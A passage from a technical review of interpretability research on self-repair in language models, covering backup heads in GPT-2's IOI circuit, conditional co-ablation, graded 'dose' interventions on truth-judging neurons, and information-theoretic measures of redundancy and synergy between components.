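Zhang and colleagues point out that the adjacent and spaced groups contain different layers, so distance may not be the cause of the difference between them. Among adjacent pairs, removing layers 10 and 11 together does 47% as much damage as the sum of removing each alone, while the figure for layers 9 and 10 is 97%. They also state that this ratio doesn't by itself establish a Hydra effect, which would require measuring how later layers change after the removal.

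### Conditional co-ablation

On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, Gong and colleagues found the super-additive damage expected from an OR gate, but only when they removed both the name movers and the backups.

| Heads removed | Sum of single damages | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

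A researcher who removed only the three name movers would have concluded that their effects were roughly additive. The interaction appears only when the components they interact with are removed too, and testing every possible set is impractical.

Conditional co-ablation avoids this search when the primary set is known. It scores every other component by how much its ablation effect grows once the primary set is gone. On IOI, the procedure is:

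1. Run the intact model and record the logits of all 50,257 tokens at the position where the answer is due.
2. Ablate one candidate head and record how the logits change.
3. Restore the candidate, ablate the three name movers together and record the new logits.
4. Ablate the candidate as well and record how the logits change from those in step 3.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4.

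Gong and colleagues repeated this for all 141 remaining heads, reusing the runs in steps 1 and 3. For a change in which the logit of token i moves by vᵢ, the size is

size = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

averaged over prompts. Here pᵢ is the token's probability in the intact model and v̄ is the average change, weighted by those probabilities. The formula ignores a shift common to all logits, which would not affect the model's predictions, and gives more weight to likely tokens. It doesn't use the right answer, so the method also works when no one has specified a task.

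### Interactions of every order

Conditional co-ablation compares a head's effect in two states, but the difference includes its interactions with every combination of the removed components. Let D(M) be the change in the logits after ablation of a set M. For a candidate u and one name mover a, the pair interaction is

I(u, a) = D(u, a) − D(u) − D(a)

which is the interaction contrast again, applied to all logits at once. A three-way interaction is whatever remains of a joint effect of three components after subtracting their single effects and pair interactions. Larger interactions follow the same pattern, so the sum of all the terms gives back the joint effect exactly.

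With name movers a, b and c gone, the effect of ablating u is

D(a, b, c, u) − D(a, b, c)

Every term without u appears in both parts and cancels, leaving D(u) and seven interactions that include u: three pairwise, three three-way and one four-way. Step 2 measures D(u) separately, so subtracting the change in step 2 from the change in step 4 gives the exact sum of the seven interactions, without measuring each one.

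This matters for a head like L11H2, which interacts with the three name movers together but hardly at all with the strongest one alone. For the backups as a whole, pair interactions contain most of the useful information. A version of the score that used only pair interactions did nearly as well, although it needed 567 runs of the model over the prompts instead of 283.

Interactions of opposite sign can cancel in the sum, so a head that interacts strongly with several name movers may still receive a low score.

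### How well it recovers the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the ranking against the eight documented backups. In this test, the AUC is the probability that a random documented backup ranks above a random other head, so a random ranking would average 0.5.

| Basis of the ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method in the intact model | 0.665 |
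| Size of the ablation effect after the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Pair interactions only | 0.927 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Conditional co-ablation with fixed normalisation | 0.983 |

Most of the improvement comes from the subtraction, because measuring only the damaged model mixes newly important heads with those that were already important. When Gong and colleagues applied the same subtraction to the gradient method, its AUC rose to 0.938. They had already proved that a dormant backup can look irrelevant in the intact model, which suggested that some such comparison would be necessary.

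Fixing the normalisation scales improved the ranking because it reduced the scores of other heads more than those of the backups. Rescaling had therefore made the backups harder to identify, and it can't be the reason they ranked highly. The result also held when mean or resample ablation replaced zero ablation, with AUCs of 0.974 and 0.961 respectively. Removing other trios of heads that did similar damage didn't reveal the backups.

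The ranking had an AUC of 0.941, but only four of the eight documented backups were in the top eight, and six were in the top 20. All eight are in the last three layers, which makes them easier to separate from the other heads. Among heads in those layers alone, the AUC was 0.909.

The labels also favour methods like conditional co-ablation, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list using only the intact model, selecting heads that attend to the right name and tend to copy it but contribute little to the answer. They found five heads, three of which were on the original list. Conditional co-ablation recovered the five with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation, so its success doesn't depend entirely on how the original labels were chosen.

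### Adding the backups to the circuit

Freezing the eight highest-scoring heads had reduced the surviving margin by 0.90 logits. Gong and colleagues then tested whether these heads were the ones missing from the known circuit. They kept only the heads in a circuit, replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages, and removed the name movers. A complete circuit should lose as much margin as the full model does after the same removal. The difference between the two losses is the circuit's incompleteness.

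| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.47 |
| With eight random heads | 0.50 |
| With the documented backups | 0.30 |
| With the eight highest-scoring heads | 0.24 |
| With the eight heads that matter most after removal | 0.18 |

The selected heads halved the incompleteness, slightly outperforming the documented backups. The heads in the last row reduced it even further, although they were ranked without the subtraction and include only one documented backup. Freezing those heads had reduced the repair by just 0.03 logits, so hardly any of it depended on their response. A set can therefore make a circuit's total loss match the model's without containing the components responsible for the repair.

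In another test, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers along with each selected set of heads and compared the result with that of removing the name movers and the documented backups. The margins differed by an average of 0.99 logits for the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation and 1.24 for random heads. A difference of 0.99 is large compared with the 1.30 logits of damage that the documented removal caused, though they call it a close match. The full distribution of predictions agreed better, with a divergence from that of the documented removal of 0.17 for the selected heads and 0.47 for random ones.

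### Weaker agreement outside the name movers

No other circuit has an established list of backups, so Gong and colleagues used freezing to create a target. They ablated a primary set, froze the remaining heads one at a time, and recorded the further loss. They repeated this for four primary sets in GPT-2 small, with three prompt templates each, for a total of twelve cases.

The rank correlation between a head's score and its measured repair was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only +0.123 (95% interval 0.047 to 0.201). It was highest for name movers (+0.204) and induction heads (+0.193), and close to zero for heads that detect duplicate tokens (+0.030). The correlation might be low partly because many heads come too early to respond, so their measured repair is zero whatever their score. Even so, the score is a poor guide to how much repair a particular head contributes.

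Gong and colleagues also tested eight models from outside the GPT-2 family. In each model, removing four induction heads plus ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation hurt copying more than removing the same four plus ten random heads. The damage averaged 6.7 times that of the random choice, but it averaged 6.9 times when the ten heads were chosen by the best gradient method, which used only the intact model. Removing any head that matters for copying adds to the damage, whether or not the head was a backup, so the test gives little evidence that conditional co-ablation finds backups in these models.

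### Why non-additive damage does not identify repair

Non-additive damage shows that the effect of removing one component depends on whether another is present, but it can occur without either component changing its output. For example, if A and B each write the same values whether or not the other is removed, and a later layer combines them like an OR gate, removing B matters only when A is missing. The contrast is then positive, and B gets a high conditional co-ablation score. L9H7 could be a real example. This documented backup comes too early to respond to the loss of the name movers, so any growth in its ablation effect must arise in later layers. Freezing a component at its normal output can distinguish this case from one where the component's output changes, because freezing has no effect if the output is unchanged.

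If the partner changes, the contrast is positive for both erasure and backup, as in the toy networks. The next table adds two more partners and growth in size, where a partner's size is the square of its effect on the margin.

| Partner | Contribution with A | Contribution without A | Interaction contrast | Growth in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Erasure | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
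| Backup | 0 | 2 | +2 | +4 |
| Opponent that becomes a supporter | −1 | 1 | +2 | 0 |
| New opponent | 0 | −2 | −2 | +4 |

Conditional co-ablation has the advantage of separating erasure from backup, because it measures growth in the size of a component's effect. But it misses a component that switches from opposing the answer to supporting it equally strongly, and it gives a component that starts opposing the answer the same score as a backup. L11H10 behaved somewhat like such a new opponent when it suppressed the prediction more strongly after L10H7 was removed.

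In the real experiment, the score covers the whole vocabulary. For each documented backup, less than 1% of the measured effect lay along the difference between the two names. The high scores therefore show that the backups' overall influence on the predictions grew, but provide very little evidence about their support for the right name.

The separate damages are more informative than either summary. Removing the eight backups does 0.30 logits of damage while the name movers are present and 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02 logits once they are gone. As a group, the backups therefore supported the answer before the name movers were removed and supported it more afterwards. Part of the increase may come from heads such as L11H2 that had opposed the answer. The increase of 0.72 logits lies between the 0.57 lost when the group was frozen and the 1.11 rise in its direct contributions. In the toy networks, these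 three figures would be equal.

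## Experiments that vary how much of a component is removed

An ablation compares a component at full strength with the same component gone, so it doesn't show how later components respond to partial removal. In the toy networks, only half-removal distinguished the switched backup from the graded one. To tell a switch from a proportional response, researchers have to change the component's signal in steps and measure the later components at each step.

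Ahmad and colleagues did this for models that judge whether a statement is true. They paired each of about 1,200 known facts with a false statement that differed only in the attribute, such as one that puts the same landmark in the wrong city. They tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The margin was the average logit of the right verdict's spellings ("True", "true" and so on) minus the average for the wrong verdict's. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs.

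In each model they found one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, with a large effect on the verdict. Giving the core the activation it has on the partner statement lowered the margin by 53% to 57%, so they credit the core with more than half of the effect. But swapping the entire statement for its partner would reverse the margin, a fall of 200%, and the core accounts for only 26% to 28% of that fall.

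### The dose scale

Let a be the core's activation on the statement the model is reading, and a′ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and their difference is Δ = a′ − a. If researchers set the core to some value v, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the core unchanged, and a dose of −1 replaces it with the partner's activation. At 0 the core is set to the midpoint between the two, so it has the same value for both statements and carries no information about which one is true.

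Any ablation of the core corresponds to some dose. Suppose the core's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner:

| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation) | −2 | +2 |
| 2 (mean ablation) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (resampled from a true statement) | +1 | −1 |
| 1 (resampled from a false statement) | −1 | +1 |

In this example, zero ablation adds support for "False" instead of neutralising the signal. On the true statement, it pushes the core further towards "False" than the false statement does. On the false statement, it doubles the core's support for "False", which is the correct verdict.

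Mean ablation is neutral here only because the midpoint of this pair equals the overall mean. If the two activations were 2.6 and 2.4, setting the core to 2 would give a dose of −5 on the first statement, because the formula divides by a small difference. Ahmad and colleagues found doses with absolute values as large as 5.1 under mean ablation. On the IOI task, mean ablation of two name movers gave median doses of +0.03 for L9H6 and 0.00 for L9H9, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs for L9H6 and 8% for L9H9.

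Resample ablation with a balanced set of statements has a roughly equal chance of producing no change or a full swap. If every pair had the same two activations, the variance of the dose would be 1. The measured variance was between 1.35 and 2.48, depending on the core.

Uneven doses may therefore explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found in self-repair from token to token. If a later component responds in proportion to the dose, random replacement values will make its response look noisy even when the proportion is fixed. It is not known how much of the variation this explains.

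### Measuring a later unit at each dose

Ahmad and colleagues studied individual neurons and single directions in which attention heads or MLPs write to the residual stream. Both are called units below. To find a unit's contribution at a given dose, they nested one intervention inside another:

1. Run the model on a statement with the core at dose λ, and record the margin.
2. Run it on the partner statement with the core at the same dose, calculated for that statement, and record the unit's activation.
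3. Repeat the first run, but give the unit the activation from the second.
4. Subtract the new margin from the first one.

A positive result means that the unit's own response to the statement supported the right verdict. The measurement is a total effect because it includes how later components respond to the unit's output.

They then fitted a straight line, which they call the affine law:

contribution = intercept + slope × λ

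Units with a negative slope are counterweights, which contribute more as the core's signal is removed, while units with a positive slope are relays, which contribute less. A single switch would instead produce a flat line with a jump.

Neuron 13033 in layer 27 of the Qwen model has an intercept of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16. On this line, its contribution is −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 at the neutral dose and −0.63 after a full swap. Its contribution therefore counts against the right verdict throughout this range, but less strongly as the dose moves towards a full swap.

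### Results in four models

Ahmad and colleagues chose the units using only the weights, looking for those that directly raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "false", "fake" and "wrong". Of these units, 81 came after a core and could respond to it.

| Model | Units tested | Counterweights | Relays | Held-out R² | Correlation of slope size with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
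| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| **All** | **81** | **52** | **16** | | |

The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the threshold.

For the held-out column, the researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the units at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the new doses, with a median error of 9% of a unit's range. This accuracy required separate intercepts for true and false statements. With a single intercept, the lines for Mistral predicted worse than a constant (R² = −0.41).

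The pretrained versions of the four models show the same kind of response, so instruction tuning didn't create it, although it made many of the responses larger.

The last column shows a test of whether the response can be predicted without running the model. For each unit, Ahmad and colleagues calculated how closely the direction the core writes matches the directions the unit reads, relative to 2,000 random units in the same layer. Units with a closer match tended to have steeper slopes, which is evidence that the coupling is part of the trained network and not an artefact of the intervention.

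The match is weaker evidence about what the coupling is for. It predicts only the size of the slope, so it can't separate counterweights from relays. It also tracks the size of a unit's contribution in the intact model about as well as it tracks the slope. A graded backup, like a counterforce, would need to read the core's output, since its response depends on how much of that output is missing. We would therefore expect a close match from either one.

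Ahmad and colleagues also checked whether normalisation could produce the response. Rescaling never changes a contribution's sign, so it can't explain why many counterweights switched from opposition to support at strong enough doses. In the three models they audited, the rescaling factor stayed between 0.89 and 1.16 at every dose. At a full swap, rescaling accounted for at most 0.6% of the response of the units they examined. But a swap replaces the core's output with another natural value, so it doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream, as deletion tends to do. The result therefore doesn't rule out rescaling as a cause in ordinary ablation studies.

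### Limits of the straight line

The law holds only for doses between −1 and +1. The researchers also tested −3, −5 and −7, doses at which the core pushes towards the wrong verdict more strongly than the partner statement would. Most responses levelled off, and only ten of the 68 units kept following their lines beyond a full swap.

The most striking reversals occur at these extreme doses. Summed over both statements, the contribution of Qwen's neuron 13033 goes from −5.7 in the intact model to +8.7 at a dose of −7. At a dose of −1, the neuron still opposes the right verdict. A unit that always opposes the core will support the right verdict once the core favors the wrong one strongly enough, so this reversal doesn't show that the unit would replace a core that had merely stopped contributing.

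Even between −1 and +1, the responses are slightly curved. Ahmad and colleagues compared three ways of predicting the 324 averages at the held-out doses:

| Prediction | Squared error, in units of the standard error |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 7,501 |
| Joining the two neighbouring measurements | 1,929 |
| Quadratic curve | 1,188 |

The curvature is small enough that adding a quadratic term hardly changes the slopes. But the held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, so the test shows only that the response is smooth and roughly straight. As Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't favour a line over other smooth curves.

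A smooth average can also come from abrupt responses on individual prompts. Suppose a unit switches on abruptly at a dose of 0.8 on one prompt, 0.3 on another and −0.4 on a third. If these thresholds are spread evenly, the average over hundreds of prompts will rise in a straight line. The published lines are averages, so they rule out a threshold shared by all prompts but not thresholds that vary from prompt to prompt.

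The models with two cores allow a further test of whether the couplings are linear. If they are, the effects of changing each core separately should add up to the effect of changing both, but they didn't add up exactly in Mistral or Gemma. At the lower doses in Mistral, changing both cores together moved the opposing units by more than the sum of the separate changes. In Gemma, the response to a full swap of both cores was 0.43, slightly less than the 0.47 total for the separate swaps (0.34 and 0.13).

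Nearly all of this evidence comes from one task, where the researchers read the verdict at a single position. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays also depends on how they chose the units, so it doesn't show that most units in a model are counterweights.

### Partial removal in the IOI circuit

In a simpler graded experiment on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues reduced the outputs of all three name movers by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. At each step they measured the size of the documented backups' outputs relative to their size in the intact model, and how much further the margin fell when they ablated a backup.

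| Share of name movers removed | Margin | Output size, backups | Output size, random heads | Extra damage from ablating a backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.583 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 2.502 | 1.038 | 1.002 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 2.441 | 1.077 | 1.003 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 2.398 | 1.114 | 1.005 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 2.357 | 1.150 | 1.006 | 0.104 |

The backups' output grows by 0.036 to 0.039 at each step, and the extra damage grows by 0.014 or 0.015. The toy network's switched backup would have shown no growth until the last row. Removing the name movers one at a time also gave a gradual rise, with output sizes of 1.000, 1.031, 1.082 and 1.150. As with the affine law, these averages could hide different thresholds on different prompts.

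The two graded experiments are closely related. If a component's activation is a single number and researchers scale it by 1 − α, the dose becomes

λ = 1 − α(1 − 2m/Δ)

This moves in a straight line from +1 to the value that zero ablation produces. A response that is proportional on one scale is therefore proportional on the other, although the endpoint of partial removal is not necessarily neutral.

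A proportional response is also weak evidence for any one mechanism, because a counterforce, a backup or many other smooth responses could produce a straight line over a moderate range. Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the outputs of six IOI heads step by step towards their values on another prompt, and the interaction between each head and the rest of the model grew roughly linearly. This held both for L9H9, whose interaction was negative, and for L8H6, whose interaction was positive. Their result on the size of the interaction explains why. Doubling the change in the head doubles the interaction, as long as the curvature of the later computation stays about the same.

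### Recruited backups or released counterweights?

The two groups disagree about what happens to the backup heads. Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant until the name movers fail, whereas Ahmad and colleagues describe the same phenomenon as "the release of a coupling already active in the clean model".

Ahmad and colleagues tested their account on IOI by treating the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 as the core. They shifted the outputs of these two heads towards the values they take on a prompt with the two names exchanged. Of the ten other heads in the circuit that come late enough to respond, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes: five documented backups, the third name mover and the negative name mover L10H7.

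L10H7 contributes most to the result, with a slope of −0.89. The slopes of the five backups range from −0.02 to −0.13 and add up to −0.31. This fits the earlier evidence that much of the repair on IOI happens because suppression stops.

The count of seven depends somewhat on the reference values and the fit. With the reference values used for the true-or-false task, all ten heads pass the test. If the fit leaves out the intact model, two of the ten no longer have reliable slopes, and L8H10 gains one even though it comes too early to respond. The response of the other negative name mover, L11H10, is curved, but it becomes nearly straight when L10H7 is moved together with the core, so L11H10 seems to respond to the name movers largely through L10H7.

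The dispute is partly about words. With fixed weights, a head's behavior after an ablation follows a rule that already existed, even if that rule is a switch. Both groups also find a gradual response. On average, the documented backups meet the definition of a counterweight, because ablating one causes a drop of 0.047 logits in the intact model and 0.104 once the name movers are removed.

Those two numbers fit neither description well. The average backup head already contributes to the correct answer before the ablation, so it isn't dormant, and it contributes more afterwards, so it isn't just opposing the answer less. The average may still combine heads of both kinds, since L11H2 promotes the wrong name in the intact model.

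### What the intercept adds

The intercept helps to separate cases that the slope cannot distinguish. At a dose of 0 the core has the same value on both statements, so any contribution that remains must come from a difference that reached the unit by another route, which a backup needs. Under the affine law, the intercept is also the contribution that would remain after an ordinary zero or mean ablation, because those ablations also give the core the same value on both statements.

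The fitted lines of Ahmad and colleagues include at least four kinds of counterweight:

| Unit | Intact model | Neutral dose | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 27, neuron 13033 | −2.95 | −1.79 | Opposes the verdict less |
| Llama, layer 22, head 1, direction 117 | −0.004 | +0.003 | Goes from opposing to supporting |
| Mistral, layer 24, neuron 4907 | +0.002 | +0.095 | Starts to support the verdict |
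| Mistral, layer 22, head 20, direction 0 | +0.22 | +0.30 | Supports the verdict more |

Only the first is a clear case of release. The third looks like a graded backup, since it contributes almost nothing while the core works normally but plays a supporting role when the core's signal is gone. The effect is small compared with Mistral's average margin of nearly 6, but Gong and colleagues would call a unit like this a dormant backup.

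Of the 52 counterweights, 33 have a negative intercept and 19 a positive one. Twelve of the positive intercepts are from Llama. None of these exceeds 0.006, and some may not differ reliably from zero. The units with negative intercepts also have the steepest slopes, which make up over 90% of the sum across all 52. So on the true-or-false task, most of the measured response is weakening opposition, as Ahmad and colleagues argue, though a few units provide new support.

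This can't settle the question for IOI, because their results for the IOI heads list slopes without intercepts, and a negative slope alone is compatible with every row of the table above.

### The case of L10H6

The two studies also differ on head L10H6. Gong and colleagues present it as an example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution tripled after they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable response from it, with a slope of −0.012 and a standard error of 0.007.

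The first study removed three name movers and the second changed only two, but that can't explain the difference, because the third name mover, L10H0, is in the same layer as L10H6 and neither head can respond to the other. The studies did use different measures, since a direct contribution leaves out what later components do with a head's output.

The difference between the interventions may matter more. Exchanging the names changes which name the name movers write, but keeps anything they write for either name, which could include a signal that some name has already been moved. Zero ablation would remove that signal too. If L10H6 responds to whether a name has arrived rather than which name it is, zero ablation would activate it and the dose experiment would leave it unchanged.

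This would also explain why most backups hardly responded when McDougall and colleagues removed only the answer's direction from the name movers' signal. The dose scale may therefore work well for finding suppressors, which react to the predicted name itself, but poorly for finding backups that react to a missing signal. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that has almost no coupling in the intact model and activates only under ablation.

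An experiment on IOI could separate these possibilities by shrinking the name movers' output in steps, with one series shrinking the whole output and another shrinking only the part that distinguishes the two names. At each step, researchers would measure every backup's contribution to the right name on individual prompts. If a head's opposition to that name only shrank towards zero, that would be release. If its support rose above the intact level, it would be providing something new. If backups responded to the first series but not the second, that would suggest they depend on a signal that the name movers have already acted. Sudden jumps on individual prompts would reveal a switch that the averages had hidden.

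## Statistics of redundancy

Ablation and dose experiments measure how a model responds to damage. Other studies measure the overlap between components directly, often by recording an intact model and calculating how much information its components share. This overlap matters for repair because a backup needs access to whatever the lost component supplied.

These calculations start from mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If a head's output always reveals which of two equally likely names is the answer, the head carries one bit about the answer.

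### Two heads and one answer

Suppose two heads have outputs X₁ and X₂, and the answer is Y. Partial information decomposition divides what the heads reveal about the answer into a redundant part R, which either head supplies on its own, unique parts U₁ and U₂, which only one head supplies, and a synergistic part S, which is available only from both heads together. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, give the relations between them:

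I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁; Y) is the mutual information between one head and the answer, and I(X₁, X₂; Y) is the mutual information between both heads together and the answer. Four small cases show how the parts differ, with all values in bits.

| Case | Head 1 alone | Head 2 alone | Both heads | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
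| Same bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Same bit plus exclusive-or | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate bits | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 each | 0 |

In the same-bit case, both heads write the answer, so the second adds no information. In the exclusive-or case, each head writes the result of its own coin toss, and the answer is 1 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match. Knowing one toss leaves the answer at 50–50, but knowing both determines it.

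In the other two cases, the answer has two bits. In one, both heads carry the first bit and together determine the second by exclusive-or. In the other, each head supplies a different bit.

Adding the single-head values and subtracting the joint value gives R − S. This is +1 for the same bit, −1 for exclusive-or, and 0 for the other two cases. R − S therefore can't distinguish heads with equal amounts of redundancy and synergy from heads with neither.

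### The choice of measure and the size of the sample

The last two rows of the table also have identical mutual information values, although their decompositions differ. The decomposition has four unknowns but only three equations, so researchers have to add a definition of redundancy before they can solve for them.

A common choice sets R to the smaller of the two single-head values. For the separate bits, this gives one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy, although the heads share nothing and do not need each other. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that this measure can find redundancy between uncorrelated sources. Some requirements behind the alternative measures contradict each other, so no measure suits every purpose. Riedl and Rosas recommend repeating an analysis with a second measure of a different kind, and first testing it on cases where the right decomposition is known.

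Limited data also makes estimates of mutual information usually too high. The simplest estimate of entropy, the uncertainty in a variable, uses the observed frequency of each outcome. With m possible outcomes and N samples, this estimate is too low by about (m − 1)/(2N) nats, according to *To BEE or not to BEE* (2025). One nat is about 1.44 bits. Calculating mutual information involves subtracting a joint entropy, which is underestimated by more because it has more possible outcomes. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) describes the same upward bias in recordings of neurons, where chance differences make a neuron look more informative than it is.

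The bias inflates estimates of synergy. For example, suppose two heads and an answer are all independent of one another, and each has four equally likely values. With 100 samples, by the formula above, each head will seem to carry about 0.06 bits of information about the answer, and the pair about 0.32 bits. Under the common definition of redundancy, this gives about 0.26 bits of synergy when the true value is zero. Riedl and Rosas therefore ask for a bias correction and a comparison with shuffled data.

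### Larger groups of components

The number of parts in a full decomposition grows so fast that Riedl and Rosas call it intractable for six or more sources. Researchers often summarise larger groups with the O-information, which *Quantifying High-order Interdependencies via Multivariate Extensions of the Mutual Information* (2019) presents as a measure of the balance between redundancy and synergy. For n variables it is

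Ω = (n − 2) × H(all) + Σ [H(Xⱼ) − H(all except Xⱼ)]

where H is entropy and the sum runs over the variables. A positive value means that redundancy dominates, and a negative value that synergy does. The formula has no special place for an answer, which counts as one more variable.

For three copies of the same bit, every entropy in the formula is 1, so Ω = 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = 1. For two coin tosses and their exclusive-or, any two variables determine the third, so the full set and every pair each have an entropy of 2, and Ω = 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1. Ω is 0 for three unrelated coin tosses and also for a system that contains both a shared bit and an exclusive-or.

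Zero is also a poor baseline for deciding whether a system is unusually synergistic. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Dark Matter*, drew systems at random and found that synergy dominates most of them, increasingly so as the systems get larger. With eight variables following a joint normal distribution, it took more than 1,000 draws to find one system with a positive Ω. They also found that models fitted only to pairwise relations underestimate synergy, even when they closely reproduce the original averages and correlations. It is unknown whether synergy dominates large real systems as strongly as it does random ones.

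Ω can be positive even when the components can't replace each other. Liardi and colleagues prove that Ω is never negative for a chain in which each variable depends only on the one before. If three components pass one bit along such a chain, Ω is 1, the same as for three components that each read the bit independently. But in the chain, each component gets the bit only from the one before, so removing any of them stops the bit from getting through.

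Redundancy is harder to estimate when outputs have many dimensions. A head in GPT-2 small, for example, produces a 64-dimensional vector before the model maps it into the residual stream. In tests on artificial data with known redundancy, *SΩI* (2024) found that competing estimators of O-information were fairly accurate when each variable had few dimensions. Its own method stayed accurate as the number of dimensions increased.

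### Redundancy and degeneracy in biology

Biologists distinguish redundancy from degeneracy, a distinction that the information measures leave out. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* defines redundancy as the presence of several structurally identical components with the same function. It defines degeneracy as the ability of structurally different components to perform the same or a similar function. Two identical kidneys would be redundant, while two different chemical pathways to the same product would be degenerate.

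Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999) developed information measures to distinguish degeneracy from redundancy. The review *Degeneracy* reports that in their simulated neural networks, increasing degeneracy always brought a large increase in complexity, meaning that the network was both specialised and integrated. Complexity was low when neurons fired independently and when they all fired together, a state of high redundancy.

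The backup heads of the IOI circuit are degenerate by this definition because they differ from the name movers and from each other in their weights and in how they treat the two names. Degeneracy means that one component could plausibly replace another without being an exact duplicate. But it only describes what components can do, so a surplus of working components can be degenerate even if none of them responds when another is removed.

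### All combinations of ten IOI heads

If the set of heads is small enough, researchers can test every combination instead of estimating information. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) did this for ten heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. For each of the 1,024 subsets, or coalitions, of these heads, they ran the model with the subset working and replaced the outputs of the rest of the ten with averages. They used 30 prompts and repeated the experiment with five different samples.

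For each head, this gives the gain in logit margin from switching it on in 512 different contexts. Aghilar and colleagues divide the range of gains into three parts:

- **unique:** the smallest gain in any context
- **redundant:** the gain when the other nine heads are off, minus the smallest gain
- **synergistic:** the largest gain in any context, minus the gain when the other nine are off

The three parts add up to the largest gain. Some results, in logits, are below.

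| Head | Role | Gain alone | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 0.15 | −1.21 | 1.37 | 0.04 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| L8H6 | Turns attention from the repeated name | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 1.14 |

L10H0 lowers the margin on its own but raises it by 0.78 in its best context. A name mover depends on earlier heads to direct it to the right name, so a circuit whose steps build on each other should have large synergistic parts.

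Aghilar and colleagues calculated the interaction contrast for each pair of heads in each of the 256 contexts formed by the other eight heads. A pair's synergy is its largest positive contrast, and its redundancy is the size of its largest negative one. The strongest redundancy, 0.226, came from a single pair, L3H0 and L5H5, which both help detect the repeated name and had zero synergy. The strongest synergy, an average of 0.383 over four pairs, was between L5H5 and the heads that turn attention away from the repeated name, with a redundancy of 0.003.

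The average is inconsistent with another of their results. Their appendix identifies L5H5 and L7H3 as the most synergistic pair, with synergy exceeding redundancy by 0.193. But L7H3 is one of the four heads in the average, and the highest of four values can't be below their mean. Either at least one of the two numbers is wrong, or they come from different calculations.

Many other pairs had both synergy and redundancy. Pairs of name movers averaged 0.272 for synergy and 0.165 for redundancy. A pair can be synergistic in one context and redundant in another, and averaging the contexts into a single signed score would hide both.

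Aghilar and colleagues also prove by example that pairwise scores can misrepresent a three-way interaction. In their example, the answer is 1 if an odd number of three random bits are 1, and any missing bit is replaced with a random one. The prediction is then no better than chance until all three bits are present. Some standard pairwise scores are zero here, so they give no sign of the interaction. Others spread it over the pairs as scores of +¼ or −¼, although no pair interacts on its own. The three-part profile gives each bit a synergistic part of ½ and no unique or redundant part. Aghilar and colleagues claim only that pairwise scores fail in a particular class of systems.

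The redundancy scores need the most caution. On artificial data with known structure, the method's estimates of pairwise redundancy correlated at only 0.26 with the true values, compared with 0.91 for pairwise synergy. The scores also depend on what replaces a missing component. In the tests on artificial data, changing the replacement values moved both the redundant and synergistic parts by about 0.1 on average.

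The ten heads include no documented backup and neither of the negative name movers. These omitted heads seem to have stayed on throughout the ten-head experiment, because the gain from L9H9 alone changed from −0.05 to −0.53 when Aghilar and colleagues enlarged the set to 26 heads. The known backups and suppressors could therefore respond in every coalition, and their responses were counted in the tested heads' scores.

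### The same word for opposite things

In the 26-head version, the two negative name movers have the largest redundant parts, 3.07 for L10H7 and 2.70 for L11H10. Working alone, L10H7 raises the margin by 1.05, presumably because it suppresses the wrong name when the damaged model predicts it. In its least favourable context, it lowers the margin by 2.02. The method counts this fall in contribution as other heads join as redundancy, even though L10H7 suppresses what those heads supply rather than duplicating it.

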